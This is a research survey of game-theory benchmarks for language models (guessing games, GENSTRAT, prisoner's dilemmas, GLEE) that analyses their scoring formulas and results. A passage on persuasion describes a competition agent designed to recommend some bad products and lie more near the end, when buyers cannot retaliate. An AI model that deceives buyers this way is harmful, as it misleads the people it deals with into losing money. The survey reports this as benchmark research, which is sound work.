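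With only two players, a guess cannot be too low. The average is exactly halfway between the two guesses, so two-thirds of it is always closer to the lower one. If the guesses are 20 and 40, for example, the average is 30 and the target is 20. The lower guess always wins, which makes 0 a weakly dominant strategy. None of the five models identified it. People often miss it too. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of conference audiences chose 0.

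A low guess in a large group may be a sensible response to a mistaken belief about the other players. Missing the dominant strategy in the two-player game, however, is a failure of reasoning, because no belief about the opponent makes another number better.

People also play differently when they know their opponents are language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) compared how the same participants played against humans and against several models. The participants who changed their play were disproportionately those who had found the dominant strategy in the two-player game.

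### Levels of reasoning

Behavioural economists often describe guesses by the number of steps of reasoning behind them. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects level-0 opponents and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22. A guess of 10 is about level 4, and no finite level gives a guess of 0.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, prefer this approach to measuring distance from equilibrium. They object that equilibrium assumes perfect rationality, which is what the test is meant to examine, and that a distance shows nothing about how a model reached its choice. Their method allows players to make random errors, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. The probability of a move is:

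e^(λ × the move's expected payoff) / the sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all moves

If one move has an expected payoff of 3 points and the other 2, a player with λ at 0 picks the better move half the time. That share rises to 73% with λ at 1 and 95% with λ at 3. Jia and colleagues set λ equal to the player's level multiplied by a number γ, which they estimate separately for each game so that a difficult game doesn't make a model look like a shallow reasoner. Players at each level also predict how players at lower levels will play. The researchers then find the average level and the γ that best fit a model's choices.

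In tests of 22 models on 13 games, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had the highest estimated levels in most games, but some much smaller models matched or beat larger ones in particular games. Asking models to explain their reasoning raised the estimated level of some and distracted others. GPT-4o's estimated level was higher when the prompt gave it female traits rather than male ones.

A level estimated from choices still reflects both reasoning ability and beliefs about the other players. Someone who could reason through ten steps but expects the others to be level-1 players will guess 22 and look like a level-2 player. A model that guesses 2 against those level-1 players will be assigned a higher level but lose. Separating the two requires an opponent whose strategy the model knows.

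### Games that no model has seen before

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test as part of a larger study. A model may know the solutions to famous games from its training data without being able to work them out, so the study uses a program, also called GENSTRAT, that invents two-player card games with betting. In one of them, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, both then choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff" at the same time.

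For the test with known opponents, three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of these games. Other models then played against the strategies, with or without a description of them in the rulebook. On the same deals, having the description improved a model's result by 0.72 chips a game. For five games, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible replies and scored each model from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

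| | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are within sampling error. The two stronger models responded almost perfectly when they knew the strategy they faced, so their lower scores against hidden strategies came from missing information. Llama, an older open model, did no better when it knew the strategy. GPT-4 Turbo showed a similar weakness in 2023, scoring below random guessing on STEER's best-response questions.

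In the main tournament, 12 models played over 40,000 matches across 50 games. All the games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). This makes equilibrium a better standard than in the guessing game, because a player who follows it in both seats can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the solution. The five strongest almost broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

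A model can break even without playing the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a perfectly random opponent but loses to anyone who notices the habit. The strongest models had a similar habit. When the same situation recurred, they nearly always made the same choice, even where the equilibrium requires some randomness. The researchers calculated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this. But the calculation assumes equilibrium play in the rest of the game, so an opponent who exploited all of a model's habits together might gain more.

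The solved games are also among the easier ones. The best and worst models were 3.3 chips per game apart across all 50 games, but 5.6 apart on the eight hardest. The gap was therefore 1.7 times as large on the hardest games, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the higher stakes in some games. The models differed most where the value of a move depended on what would happen later in the deal. When another model rated their written reasoning, planning ahead was associated with higher winnings in those games, but reasoning about the opponent was not associated with a comparable gain. Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so a player had little chance to learn about its opponent.

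### One tendency, two scores

A zero-sum game has no joint gain, so it can't test whether players cooperate. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* uses a version in which two players get 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12. Defecting is a dominant strategy in a single round. Backward induction gives the same result over ten rounds, because the players will defect in the tenth whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

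The benchmark therefore scores rationality in both versions by how often a model defects. If the game has no last round, however, the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation between patient players. For that version, the benchmark scores efficiency, with this formula:

efficiency = (actual payoff − minimum payoff) / (maximum payoff − minimum payoff)

The definition refers to the highest and lowest payoffs the player might receive. With the points above, two players who cooperate each score (40 − 12) / (50 − 12), or 0.74, while a player who defects against a cooperator scores 1. Averaging over both players ranks the outcomes correctly (0.74 for mutual cooperation, 0.50 if one defects and 0.34 if both do), but perfect cooperation still scores below 1, whereas a formula based on joint gain would give it a score of 1.

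The researchers tested 20 models released between 2022 and 2024. Most, including GPT-4, scored lower than people on the tasks that the benchmark classes as game theory, where people averaged 0.72. But almost all the models scored higher than people in the cooperation and coordination games. The researchers suggested that the game-theory tasks were too complex for most of the models.

A simpler possibility is that the scores reflect how much a model cooperates rather than how well it reasons. Four of the six game-theory tests reward selfish moves: two are prisoner's dilemmas, and in the other two, players choose how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. A model that cooperates more than people do would score below them on these four tests and above them on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round, even if it reasoned equally well. The instructions may also have affected the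 scores. The published prompts for two of the games include instructions to act as a human player and to maximise earnings, and a model that took the first instruction seriously would copy human departures from equilibrium.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Later models differ so much in how often they cooperate that cooperation is worth measuring separately. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Strategic depth scores (based on guessing games and similar tasks) ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, and coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows results for five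 of the models, in percent.

| | Overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The overall rates pool ten games, and the models didn't all face the same opponents. The 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, themselves and a set of programmed strategies. The nine most advanced, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the programmed strategies, and only once in each combination. A model that responds in kind will cooperate more if its opponents do. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for opponents of the cheaper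 Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated only half the time and it had responded in the same way, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first.

The gap between the most and least cooperative models is too large for differences in their opponents to explain. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so no choice of opponents would have made it look cooperative. It is fairer to compare models by how often they cooperated after their opponent did, a rate that ranges from 2.1% to 92.8%.

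Affonso also reports how cooperation changed over successive models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Google's rate fell to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who replaces an agent with a newer version therefore can't predict whether it will cooperate more or less than the old one.

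The claim that strategic depth has converged is less secure, because one of the five games used to score it seems to have the wrong answer. Each player requests between $11 and $20. As Affonso describes the rules, both get what they asked for if the requests total $20 or less, and otherwise only the player with the lower request gets paid. The stated equilibrium is $15 each. But two requests of at least $11 total at least $22, so only the lower request can ever win, and either player could do better by switching from $15 to $14. The actual equilibrium is $11 each.

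Most of the other games in this group are classics, which models could know from their training data. On GENSTRAT's new games, Llama 3.3 70B finished far behind the leading models, and the differences grew with difficulty. Models may score similarly on familiar games only because those games are too easy or too well known to reveal the differences.

### Is it irrational to cooperate in the last round?

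The prompts in Affonso's study stated how many rounds there would be. In the standard prisoner's dilemma of the study, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting in round 10 gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, and nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of the ninth rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, while people usually do so 10% to 20% of the time. (These rates pool several games. In one of them, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, so some restraint is part of equilibrium play.)

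One reading is that Opus 4.6 made a mistake. Cooperating in earlier rounds can be rational even for a player who cares only about points. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues showed that if a player might be the kind who returns cooperation, it can be worthwhile to build a reputation for cooperating and defect near the end. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's pattern to this strategy. The argument no longer applies in the last round, where a player can work out that defecting earns more points without a long chain of reasoning or a guess about the opponent. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, as if it followed one rule throughout, cooperating with those who cooperate. The mistake may have been to keep applying this rule after the reason for it had gone.

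The other reading is that the points do not represent the model's utility. A player who values fairness may prefer 3 points each to 5 for itself and 0 for the other. Affonso favours this explanation, citing the models' written references to fairness and mutual benefit, though he accepts that they may not have applied backward induction. Written reasons are weak evidence on their own, but the models' choices can help narrow down what such a preference would have to be.

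Suppose first that a player values each of the opponent's points as much as w of its own points. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the player cooperates if w is above 1/4. Anyone generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator should therefore also cooperate with a known defector. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation but only 4.5% after defection, so simple generosity doesn't explain its behaviour.

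A dislike of unequal outcomes fits better. Suppose a player loses c points of utility for every point by which it finishes ahead, and dislikes finishing behind. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5c, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if c is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating would leave the player poorer and behind, so it defects. Both predictions match Opus 4.6's response rates.

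The explanation makes a further prediction that could prove it wrong. The study also included a mild version of the game, where a lone defector gets 4 points, and a harsh one, where the lone defector gets 7. Cooperating in the last round requires c to be above 0.25 in the mild version and about 0.57 in the harsh one. A player with c at 0.5 should therefore cooperate with a cooperator in the mild and standard versions and defect in the harsh one. A model that follows a fixed rule would not show this pattern. The reported last-round rates combine the versions, but anyone could check the prediction against the raw data, which are public.

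Stating a goal in the prompt would also help. Affonso's prompts, as he describes them, give the rules, the history and a question, but no instruction to maximise points, so it is hard to call a model irrational for not maximising them. He planned versions with stated goals but did not run them at scale. If a model that is told to care only about its own points still cooperates in round 10, fairness is no longer a good reason for its choice, since it has either miscalculated or ignored the instruction.

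Who bears the cost matters more to a customer than which reading is right. If the points are dollars from the customer's account, an agent that cooperates in the last round gives away $2 without authorisation. A customer who expects to deal with the same supplier again may be glad that it cooperated, but those future dealings mean that this was not really the last round.

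## How GLEE scores bargaining, selling and persuasion

In the single-move games, a player could influence an opponent only through its choices. In half the configurations of GLEE, built by Shapira and colleagues, players can also write whatever they like alongside their moves. GLEE has three kinds of game, in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns. In bargaining, they divide a sum of money. In negotiation, Alice tries to sell Bob a product and they haggle over the price. In persuasion, the price is fixed, and Alice recommends products whose quality Bob can't see.

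| | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | Each player's discount factor: 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 | Each player's value for the product: 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times the stakes | Chance of a good product: 1/3, 0.5 or 0.8. Its value to Bob: 1.2, 1.25, 2, 3 or 4 times the price |
| Stakes | $100, $10,000 or $1 million | The same | The same |
| Rounds | 12, or many with no stated end | 1, 10, or many with no stated end | 20 |
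| Information | Players know each other's discount factors or don't | Players know each other's values or don't | Alice knows what a good product is worth to Bob or doesn't |
| Messages | Offers only, or offers with text | The same | Yes-or-no signals, or text |
| Buyer | | | One buyer throughout, or a new one each round |
| Configurations | 384 | 576 | 360 |

The 1,320 configurations are all the combinations of these settings. Only some of the settings should affect behaviour. For example, an impatient bargainer should settle for less, but a player who cares only about money should demand the same share of $100 as of $1 million.

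GLEE scores the outcome of each game and does not score the text separately, so a clever argument or a lie affects the score only if it changes what the players agree to.

### Dividing a sum of money

Alice proposes a split in odd-numbered rounds and Bob in even-numbered ones, until one accepts the other's offer. If neither ever accepts, both get nothing. If a player's discount factor is 0.9, money loses 10% of its value to that player with each round of delay, which the prompts describe as inflation.

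In a sample game, Alice and Bob have $1,000 to divide. Each round of delay costs Bob 10% and Alice nothing. Alice proposes to keep $900, with a message that begins "Let's start fair." Bob refuses and proposes $500 each, and Alice accepts.

Suppose the players agree in round t and Alice gets a share x of the money. If her discount factor is a and Bob's is b, the scores are:

efficiency = a^(t − 1) × x + b^(t − 1) × (1 − x)

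fairness = 1 − 4 × (x − ½)²

The sample game ended in round two with an even split, so its efficiency is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 and its fairness is 1.

The theoretical benchmark is Rubinstein's solution for a game with no last round. Let x be the share Alice keeps when she proposes and y the share Bob keeps when he proposes. Alice should offer Bob exactly what waiting is worth to him, so 1 − x = b × y. By the same reasoning, Bob should offer Alice 1 − y = a × x. Solving the two equations gives:

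x = (1 − b) / (1 − a × b)

If Alice's discount factor a is 0.9 and Bob's discount factor b is 0.8, Alice keeps 0.2 / 0.28, or 71.4%. Bob could get 35.7% by waiting a round, but that is worth only 28.6% to him now, so he accepts 28.6% immediately. Most of Alice's advantage comes from being more patient. If both discount factors were 0.9, she would keep only 52.6%, which is still more than half because she moves first.

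The equilibrium outcome scores 1 for efficiency and 0.816 for fairness. If the players instead agree on a 60–40 split in round three, efficiency is 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.742 and fairness is 0.96. But both players are worse off than in equilibrium. After two rounds of delay, Alice's 60% is worth 48.6% of the original sum to her, and Bob's 40% is worth 25.6% to him, less than the 28.6% he could have had at the start. The fairness score is higher because it is calculated from the 60–40 split without discounting for the delay.

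The benchmark changes if the players know when the game ends. In a 12-round game, Bob makes the last offer and could then keep everything. Working back from that offer with the same discount factors shows that Alice should keep 61.5% in round one. If neither player loses anything by waiting, Bob can refuse every offer until round 12 and get the whole sum. If neither player loses by waiting and there is no last round, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and theory allows any split.

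GLEE's open-ended games have a final round, but the players don't know when it is. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aglan, 2026) describes a rule-based agent that they entered in a GLEE competition in August 2026. They put the hidden end at round 99, and their agent allows for a sudden stop by multiplying both discount factors by 0.97. In the example, this lowers Alice's share from 71.4% to 69.4%. When Bob's discount factor is hidden, Alice has to guess how patient he is to calculate a share.

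### Agreeing on a price

In negotiation, the players again alternate offers, but delay doesn't reduce their payoffs. If Alice sells the product to Bob, she gains the price minus its value to her, and he gains its value to him minus the price. The instructions also let Alice stop at any time and sell to another buyer, John, who will pay exactly what the product is worth to her, so she gains nothing from that sale.

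The basic benchmark is that no player should accept a price that leaves them worse off. If the players know each other's values, backward induction gives a more precise benchmark. Suppose Alice is selling Bob a product worth $80 to her and $120 to him. In a one-round game, Alice makes the only offer, so she asks for $120 and takes the whole $40 gain. In a ten-round game, Bob makes the last offer, so he can hold out for $80 and take the whole gain himself.

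Efficiency is 1 in two cases: if Alice values the product at least as much as Bob does and keeps it, or if Bob values it more and buys it at a price between their two values. In all other cases it is 0. Fairness depends on how far the price is from the midpoint of the two values:

fairness = 1 − 4 × ((price − midpoint) / stakes)²

When values are hidden, even a rational seller can't always score 1 for efficiency. Suppose Alice has one offer, values the product at $80, and knows that Bob's value is equally likely to be $80, $100, $120 or $150. Her most profitable price is $120, but she then loses the sale whenever Bob's value is $100, so her average efficiency is 0.75.

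### Recommending a product

Persuasion lasts 20 rounds. In each round, Alice learns whether the product is good and sends Bob a message. Bob then decides whether to buy, and finds out the quality afterwards. Alice earns the same from every sale, while Bob gains only from good products, since bad ones are worth nothing to him. A single long-term buyer sees the whole history, but a new buyer sees only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product.

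Efficiency is the share of good products that Bob buys. Fairness is the share of bad products that he doesn't buy.

Suppose half the products are good, and a good one is worth 1.2 times the price to Bob. Without more information, Bob shouldn't buy, because a product is worth on average 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times its price to him. Alice's messages don't help him in a single round because they are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and don't commit her to anything. If "this one is good" persuaded Bob to buy, Alice would write it about every product, and he would have no reason to believe it.

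Playing 20 rounds doesn't change this if Bob is certain that Alice cares only about sales. As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, backward induction from the last round gives the same result in every round. The prediction is no sales, with an efficiency of 0 and a fairness of 1.

A seller who could commit to a policy would do much better. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this case in 2011, under the name Bayesian persuasion. Suppose Alice could publish a binding rule that recommends every good product and a fraction q of the bad ones. If p is the chance that a product is good and v is the value of a good product relative to the price, a recommended product is good with probability:

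p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Bob should buy if this probability multiplied by v is at least 1. The largest q that still persuades him is:

q = p × (v − 1) / (1 − p), or 1 if that is smaller

With p at 0.5 and v at 1.2, q is 0.2, so Alice recommends all the good products and 20% of the bad ones. Five out of six recommended products are then good, which is just enough for Bob to buy. In 20 rounds, Alice sells 12 products on average instead of the 10 she would sell by being honest. The outcome scores 1 for efficiency and 0.8 for fairness.

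GLEE gives Alice no way to commit, because she sees each product before choosing her message. With a long-term buyer who thinks she might be honest, her reputation can partly replace commitment. Srivastava and Aglan's agent applies the formula for q to this case when Bob would not otherwise buy and the agent knows v. It uses a fraction of q to limit how much it lies overall. It is mostly honest in the early rounds and lies near the end, when the buyer has too little time left to punish it.

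### Where the formulas go wrong

In bargaining, any immediate agreement has an efficiency of 1, so a model can get a perfect efficiency score by accepting every first offer. This holds even if Alice keeps everything, in which case only the fairness score of 0 shows that the split is unequal.

When both discount factors are 1, as in 24 of the 384 configurations, delay doesn't reduce the players' payoffs, and a deal in round 12 also scores 1. If only one player has a discount factor of 1, the efficiency of a late deal depends on how the players split the money. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 1, Bob's is 0.8, and they agree in round three. An even split scores 0.82, while a deal that gives Alice 90% scores 0.964.

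A failed deal has a fairness of 1 in both bargaining and negotiation. Shapira and colleagues justify this by noting that both players get the same utility, and they add that the outcome is also the least efficient. Including failed deals can make average fairness misleading. Suppose one model reaches 80–20 splits half the time and no deal the other half, while another always reaches 75–25 splits. The first model's average fairness is 0.82 and the second's is 0.75, although every deal the first model made was less even. It would be better to report fairness for completed deals only, along with the share of games that ended in a deal.

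The negotiation formulas have further problems. The table gives some examples with stakes of $100.

| Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Price | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $120 | $100 | $20 | $20 | 1 | 1 |
| $80 | $120 | $130 | $50 | −$10 | 0 | 0.64 |
| $120 | $80 | $100 | −$20 | −$20 | 0 | 1 |
| $100 | $120 | $120 | $20 | $0 | 1 | 0.96 |
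| $80 | $150 | $150 | $70 | $0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| $80 | $150 | No sale | $0 | $0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Bob pays $10 more than the product is worth to him. The product still goes to the person who values it more, and the players realise the full joint gain of $40, but the efficiency is 0 because the formula also depends on whether either player trades at a loss. A customer would want to know about a loss, but a score of 0 doesn't show whether an agent overpaid or failed to buy.

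Alice takes the whole gain in both the fourth and fifth rows, yet the fairness scores are 0.96 and 0.51, because the formula divides by the stakes instead of by the gap between the two values. In bargaining, taking everything scores 0. Fairness scores therefore cannot be compared between the games, or even between two negotiations with different values.

Efficiency in negotiation also does not depend on the size of the gain. Missing a sale that would have created $70 of value lowers a pair's efficiency score no more than missing one that would have created $20.

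In persuasion, the efficiency formula matches the general definition. Selling a bad product for $100 transfers $100 from Bob to Alice, so only sales of good products add to the joint gain. Fairness, however, has little to do with how the players share that gain. In the commitment example, fairness is 0.8, but Bob gains nothing overall because his losses on two bad products cancel his gains on ten good ones. If a good product were worth four times the price, Bob should buy even without information, so Alice could recommend everything. Fairness would fall to 0, but at a price of $100 Bob would gain $2,000 on average over the 20 rounds.

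(The formula is also undefined if there are no bad products to avoid. This happens in about 1% of games when 80% of products are good.)

Self-gain is just what a player earned, so it avoids most of these difficulties. Whether a low self-gain is a mistake depends on what the player was trying to do. Human sellers in negotiation are told to earn as much as they can, but the sample bargaining prompt gives the rules without a goal. In persuasion, human sellers are asked on screen for a message to the buyer to "help them decide whether to buy the product". A seller who tells the truth may earn less but has still followed that instruction.

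### Comparing models that met different configurations

Shapira and colleagues had 13 models play each other and themselves, which gives 169 pairings when the roles of Alice and Bob count separately. Across 384 bargaining configurations, that makes almost 65,000 possible combinations, but the models played only 32,500 bargaining games. Each model therefore played a different set of games, so a simple average could be misleading.

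Suppose model X has an efficiency of 0.80 with impatient players and 0.90 with patient ones, while model Y has 0.75 and 0.85. X is 0.05 higher in both cases. But if 80% of X's games are with impatient players and 80% of Y's are with patient ones, X averages 0.82 and Y averages 0.83.

Linear regression corrects for this by estimating the effects of the settings and the players together:

predicted score = baseline + effects of the settings + effect of Alice's model + effect of Bob's model

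In the example, the regression would attribute ten points to patience and five to the choice of model. Shapira and colleagues fit a separate regression for each of the three games and each of four measures: efficiency, fairness, Alice's gain and Bob's gain. They report effects relative to a default configuration, which for bargaining has discount factors of 0.9, stakes of $10,000, full information, no text and no stated end.

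GLEE's regression treats each combination of length, information and messages as a single setting (in persuasion, type of buyer replaces length). The effect of free text can therefore depend on whether the players know each other's discount factors. The other effects are additive, so the regression assumes that a model's advantage is the same in every configuration. If model X beats model Y by ten points in short games and loses by ten in long ones, the estimated difference could be anything from −10 to 10, depending on how many games of each kind they played.

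To check the method, Shapira and colleagues compared it with XGBoost and CatBoost, two machine-learning methods that can capture such interactions. All three had a typical error of 0.134 in predicting Alice's share of a bargain, so the researchers concluded that the relationships are largely linear. But the check could miss small interactions. If a language model did 1.5 points better than the regression predicts in half its games and 1.5 points worse in the other half, capturing this would reduce the error only from 0.134 to 0.133. A difference of 1.5 points is still large here, because most of the models were within three points of each other as Alice.

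The assumption that the effects add up matters even more for comparisons with people, who played only 195 of the 1,320 configurations, always against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Any estimate of how they would do elsewhere relies on that assumption.

### Averages depend on the mix

Regression also can't determine which configurations should count. Shapira and colleagues warn that their averages are highly sensitive to the mix of configurations, and they recommend choosing settings to suit the application. A researcher studying an economy with high inflation, for example, would use lower discount factors. An even split in round three has an average efficiency of 0.84 across GLEE's discount factors, but only 0.64 if both players' factors are 0.8.

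The mix matters even more in negotiation. GLEE uses 16 pairs of values for the product, and in ten of them Bob values it no more than Alice does. An agent that refuses every deal would therefore have an average efficiency of 0.625 and a perfect fairness score. If buyers always valued the product more than sellers did, the same agent's efficiency would be 0.

### Percentiles in the 2026 competition

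The GLEE Competition of August 2026, in which agents played each other and people live, compared players in another way. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, explain, it converted each payoff to a percentile q among results for the same configuration and role, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. Each game then moved the agent's rating towards:

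2000 + 8000 × (q − 0.5)

A median result moves the rating towards 2,000 and a result at the 60th percentile moves it towards 2,800. This method doesn't need to assume that a model has the same advantage in every configuration, because it compares each result with others from the same configuration. But it makes the rating depend on who else is playing. Suppose half the players in a configuration get exactly 50% of the money, a quarter get 45% and a quarter get 55%. A player who gets 51% beats three quarters of them and one who gets 49% beats only a quarter, so a difference of two percentage points in money changes the formula's result by 4,000 points.

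The rating also leaves out two of GLEE's three measures, efficiency and fairness. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), whose agent won, note in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* that only a player's own payoff counts. A deal that increases the total gain earns a player no credit unless that player gets some of the increase. A high rating is therefore no evidence that an agent produces efficient or fair outcomes.

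Small differences in rating may not mean much. Srivastava and Aglan ran four agents that ended the GLEE Competition with the same policy but with ratings ranging from 2,033 to 2,098. The standings rank each account by its best agent, which favours entrants who run several copies.

A rating also doesn't measure how closely an agent follows the theory. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) notes that each of the three games has a clear theoretical reference point, but that none of these predicts how a mixed population will react to repeated pressure. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) reports that equilibrium strategies can fail when opponents don't behave as the theory assumes. When Srivastava and Aglan replayed their bargaining games with an equilibrium-only strategy, it scored about 2,000 points, or 25 percentile points, below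 their actual policy, although part of that estimate relies on a model of how opponents would have responded.

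## What models and people did in games played in conversation

To build GLEE's dataset, Shapira and colleagues had 13 models released in 2024 and early 2025 play 80,100 games, making 587,000 decisions. They also recruited 3,405 people to play against one of the models. Their results come from regressions, so a 2-point difference in efficiency means a score 0.02 higher in otherwise similar games.

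### More rounds and more information

In GLEE's bargaining games, complete information lowered both efficiency and fairness, though it might be expected to help players agree. Complete information here means that each player knows how quickly money loses value for the other.

| Rounds | Messages | Effect on efficiency | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated end | Offers with text | −1.2 | −3.5 |
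| No stated end | Offers only | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| 12 | Offers with text | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| 12 | Offers only | −2.9 | −3.8 |

Both scores also fell when players could only send offers, by well over the margin of error of about half a point on each estimate, and efficiency fell further without text than with it. The table, calculated from estimates published by Shapira and colleagues, therefore contradicts their statement that the falls seem to happen only when players can send text. They also suggest that some classic results in economics may not hold once players can talk.

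The fall in fairness may reflect good play. A patient player who knows that the other is impatient can demand more, so theory predicts an uneven split. The fall in efficiency is harder to explain as good play, because theory also predicts that fully informed players agree in the first round.

In negotiation, knowing what the product is worth to the other side (complete information) raised efficiency by 7 to 13 points. Players who know both values can see immediately whether any price would suit them both.

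Longer interaction mostly improved efficiency but changed fairness in bargaining by less than a point, although Shapira and colleagues also conclude that it consistently improved both. Efficiency was 3 to 4 points higher in bargaining games with no stated end than in 12-round games, and 9 to 11 points higher in ten-round negotiations than in single offers. But when players didn't know each other's values, negotiations with no stated end were about 4 points less efficient than ten-round ones, perhaps because a deadline pushed players to settle.

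### When players can write freely

In bargaining, adding text to the offers slightly raised both efficiency, by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and fairness, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. In negotiation, it changed efficiency little. Shapira and colleagues report that it made negotiations fairer, but their estimates are mixed. Adding text lowered fairness by about a point when values were hidden and the game lasted more than one round.

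Text had a much larger effect in persuasion, where the alternative was a yes-or-no signal.

| Buyer | Seller knows what a good product is worth to the buyer | Effect of text on efficiency | Effect of text on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One throughout | Yes | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| One throughout | No | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| New each round | Yes | −19.0 | −22.0 |
| New each round | No | −11.5 | −15.6 |

Buyers who read text bought fewer good products (lower efficiency) and more bad ones (lower fairness). If ten of the 20 products were good, the effect of text in the first row would mean that the buyer bought about 1.4 fewer good products and 1.3 more bad ones. The seller would sell almost as many products, so the buyer would bear nearly all the harm.

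Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language helps players coordinate when there is no fact to discover, as in dividing money, but adds noise when there is one, such as a product's quality. Another possibility is that text makes lies harder to count. A buyer can easily count how often "yes" was false, but a message like "solid value for the price" may not clearly be a lie even if the product is bad. If so, requiring sellers to attach a yes or no to their text should reverse much of the harm.

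The style of the text seems to matter less. In the August 2026 GLEE Competition, the agents described in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* randomly varied how they worded their recommendations. They sold about as much with a bare "Yes." or "No." as with a standard sentence. With persuasive rhetoric they sold 4.4 points less, although the margin of error just includes zero.

The seller's recommendations mattered more. In a preregistered experiment, the same agents recommended all the good products and a randomly chosen fraction of the bad ones, from none to all. In games where a buyer would profit on average from buying blindly, recommending everything raised sales from 61% of rounds to 81%. In games where blind buying would lose money, it lowered sales by about 7 percentage points. Both effects are in the direction theory predicts for a rational buyer, but the gain in the first case was only about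 half the predicted size. Buyers also reacted to experience. Sellers who recommended everything sold in 78% of first rounds, but by round six they sold in 46%, no more than honest sellers did.

### Choosing a model is also a game

In bargaining, no model was best against every opponent, so a customer who sends a model to bargain has to consider which model the other side will send. Among the 13 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most as Bob. Mistral Large was the best model to play Alice against it, but ranked only 11th as Alice overall.

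Shapira and colleagues treat the choice of model as a game. Alice and Bob each pick one of the 13 models, knowing which kind of game it will play but not the exact configuration, and each receives the average payoff their model earns against the other's. If neither picks at random, bargaining has one equilibrium, in which Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Negotiation has two equilibria, one in which Alice picks Gemini 2.0 Flash and Bob picks Gemini 1.5 Pro, and another in which Alice picks Llama 3.1 405B and Bob picks Grok 2. A seller in negotiation therefore has to guess which equilibrium the buyer expects to choose well.

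These exact pairings may not be reliable. Each pair of models played about 190 bargaining games, and the regression's typical error for a single game was 0.134, so a pair's average payoff has a standard error of about 0.01, or one point. Most of the models were within three points of each other as Alice, so the highest of the 13 averages may be highest by chance.

A model's rank can depend on its role. In bargaining, OpenAI's o3-mini earned 6.9 points less than Gemini 1.5 Flash when playing Alice and 1.4 points more when playing Bob, with margins of error below one point. Using the same model on both sides neither raised nor lowered efficiency or fairness.

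### People against one model

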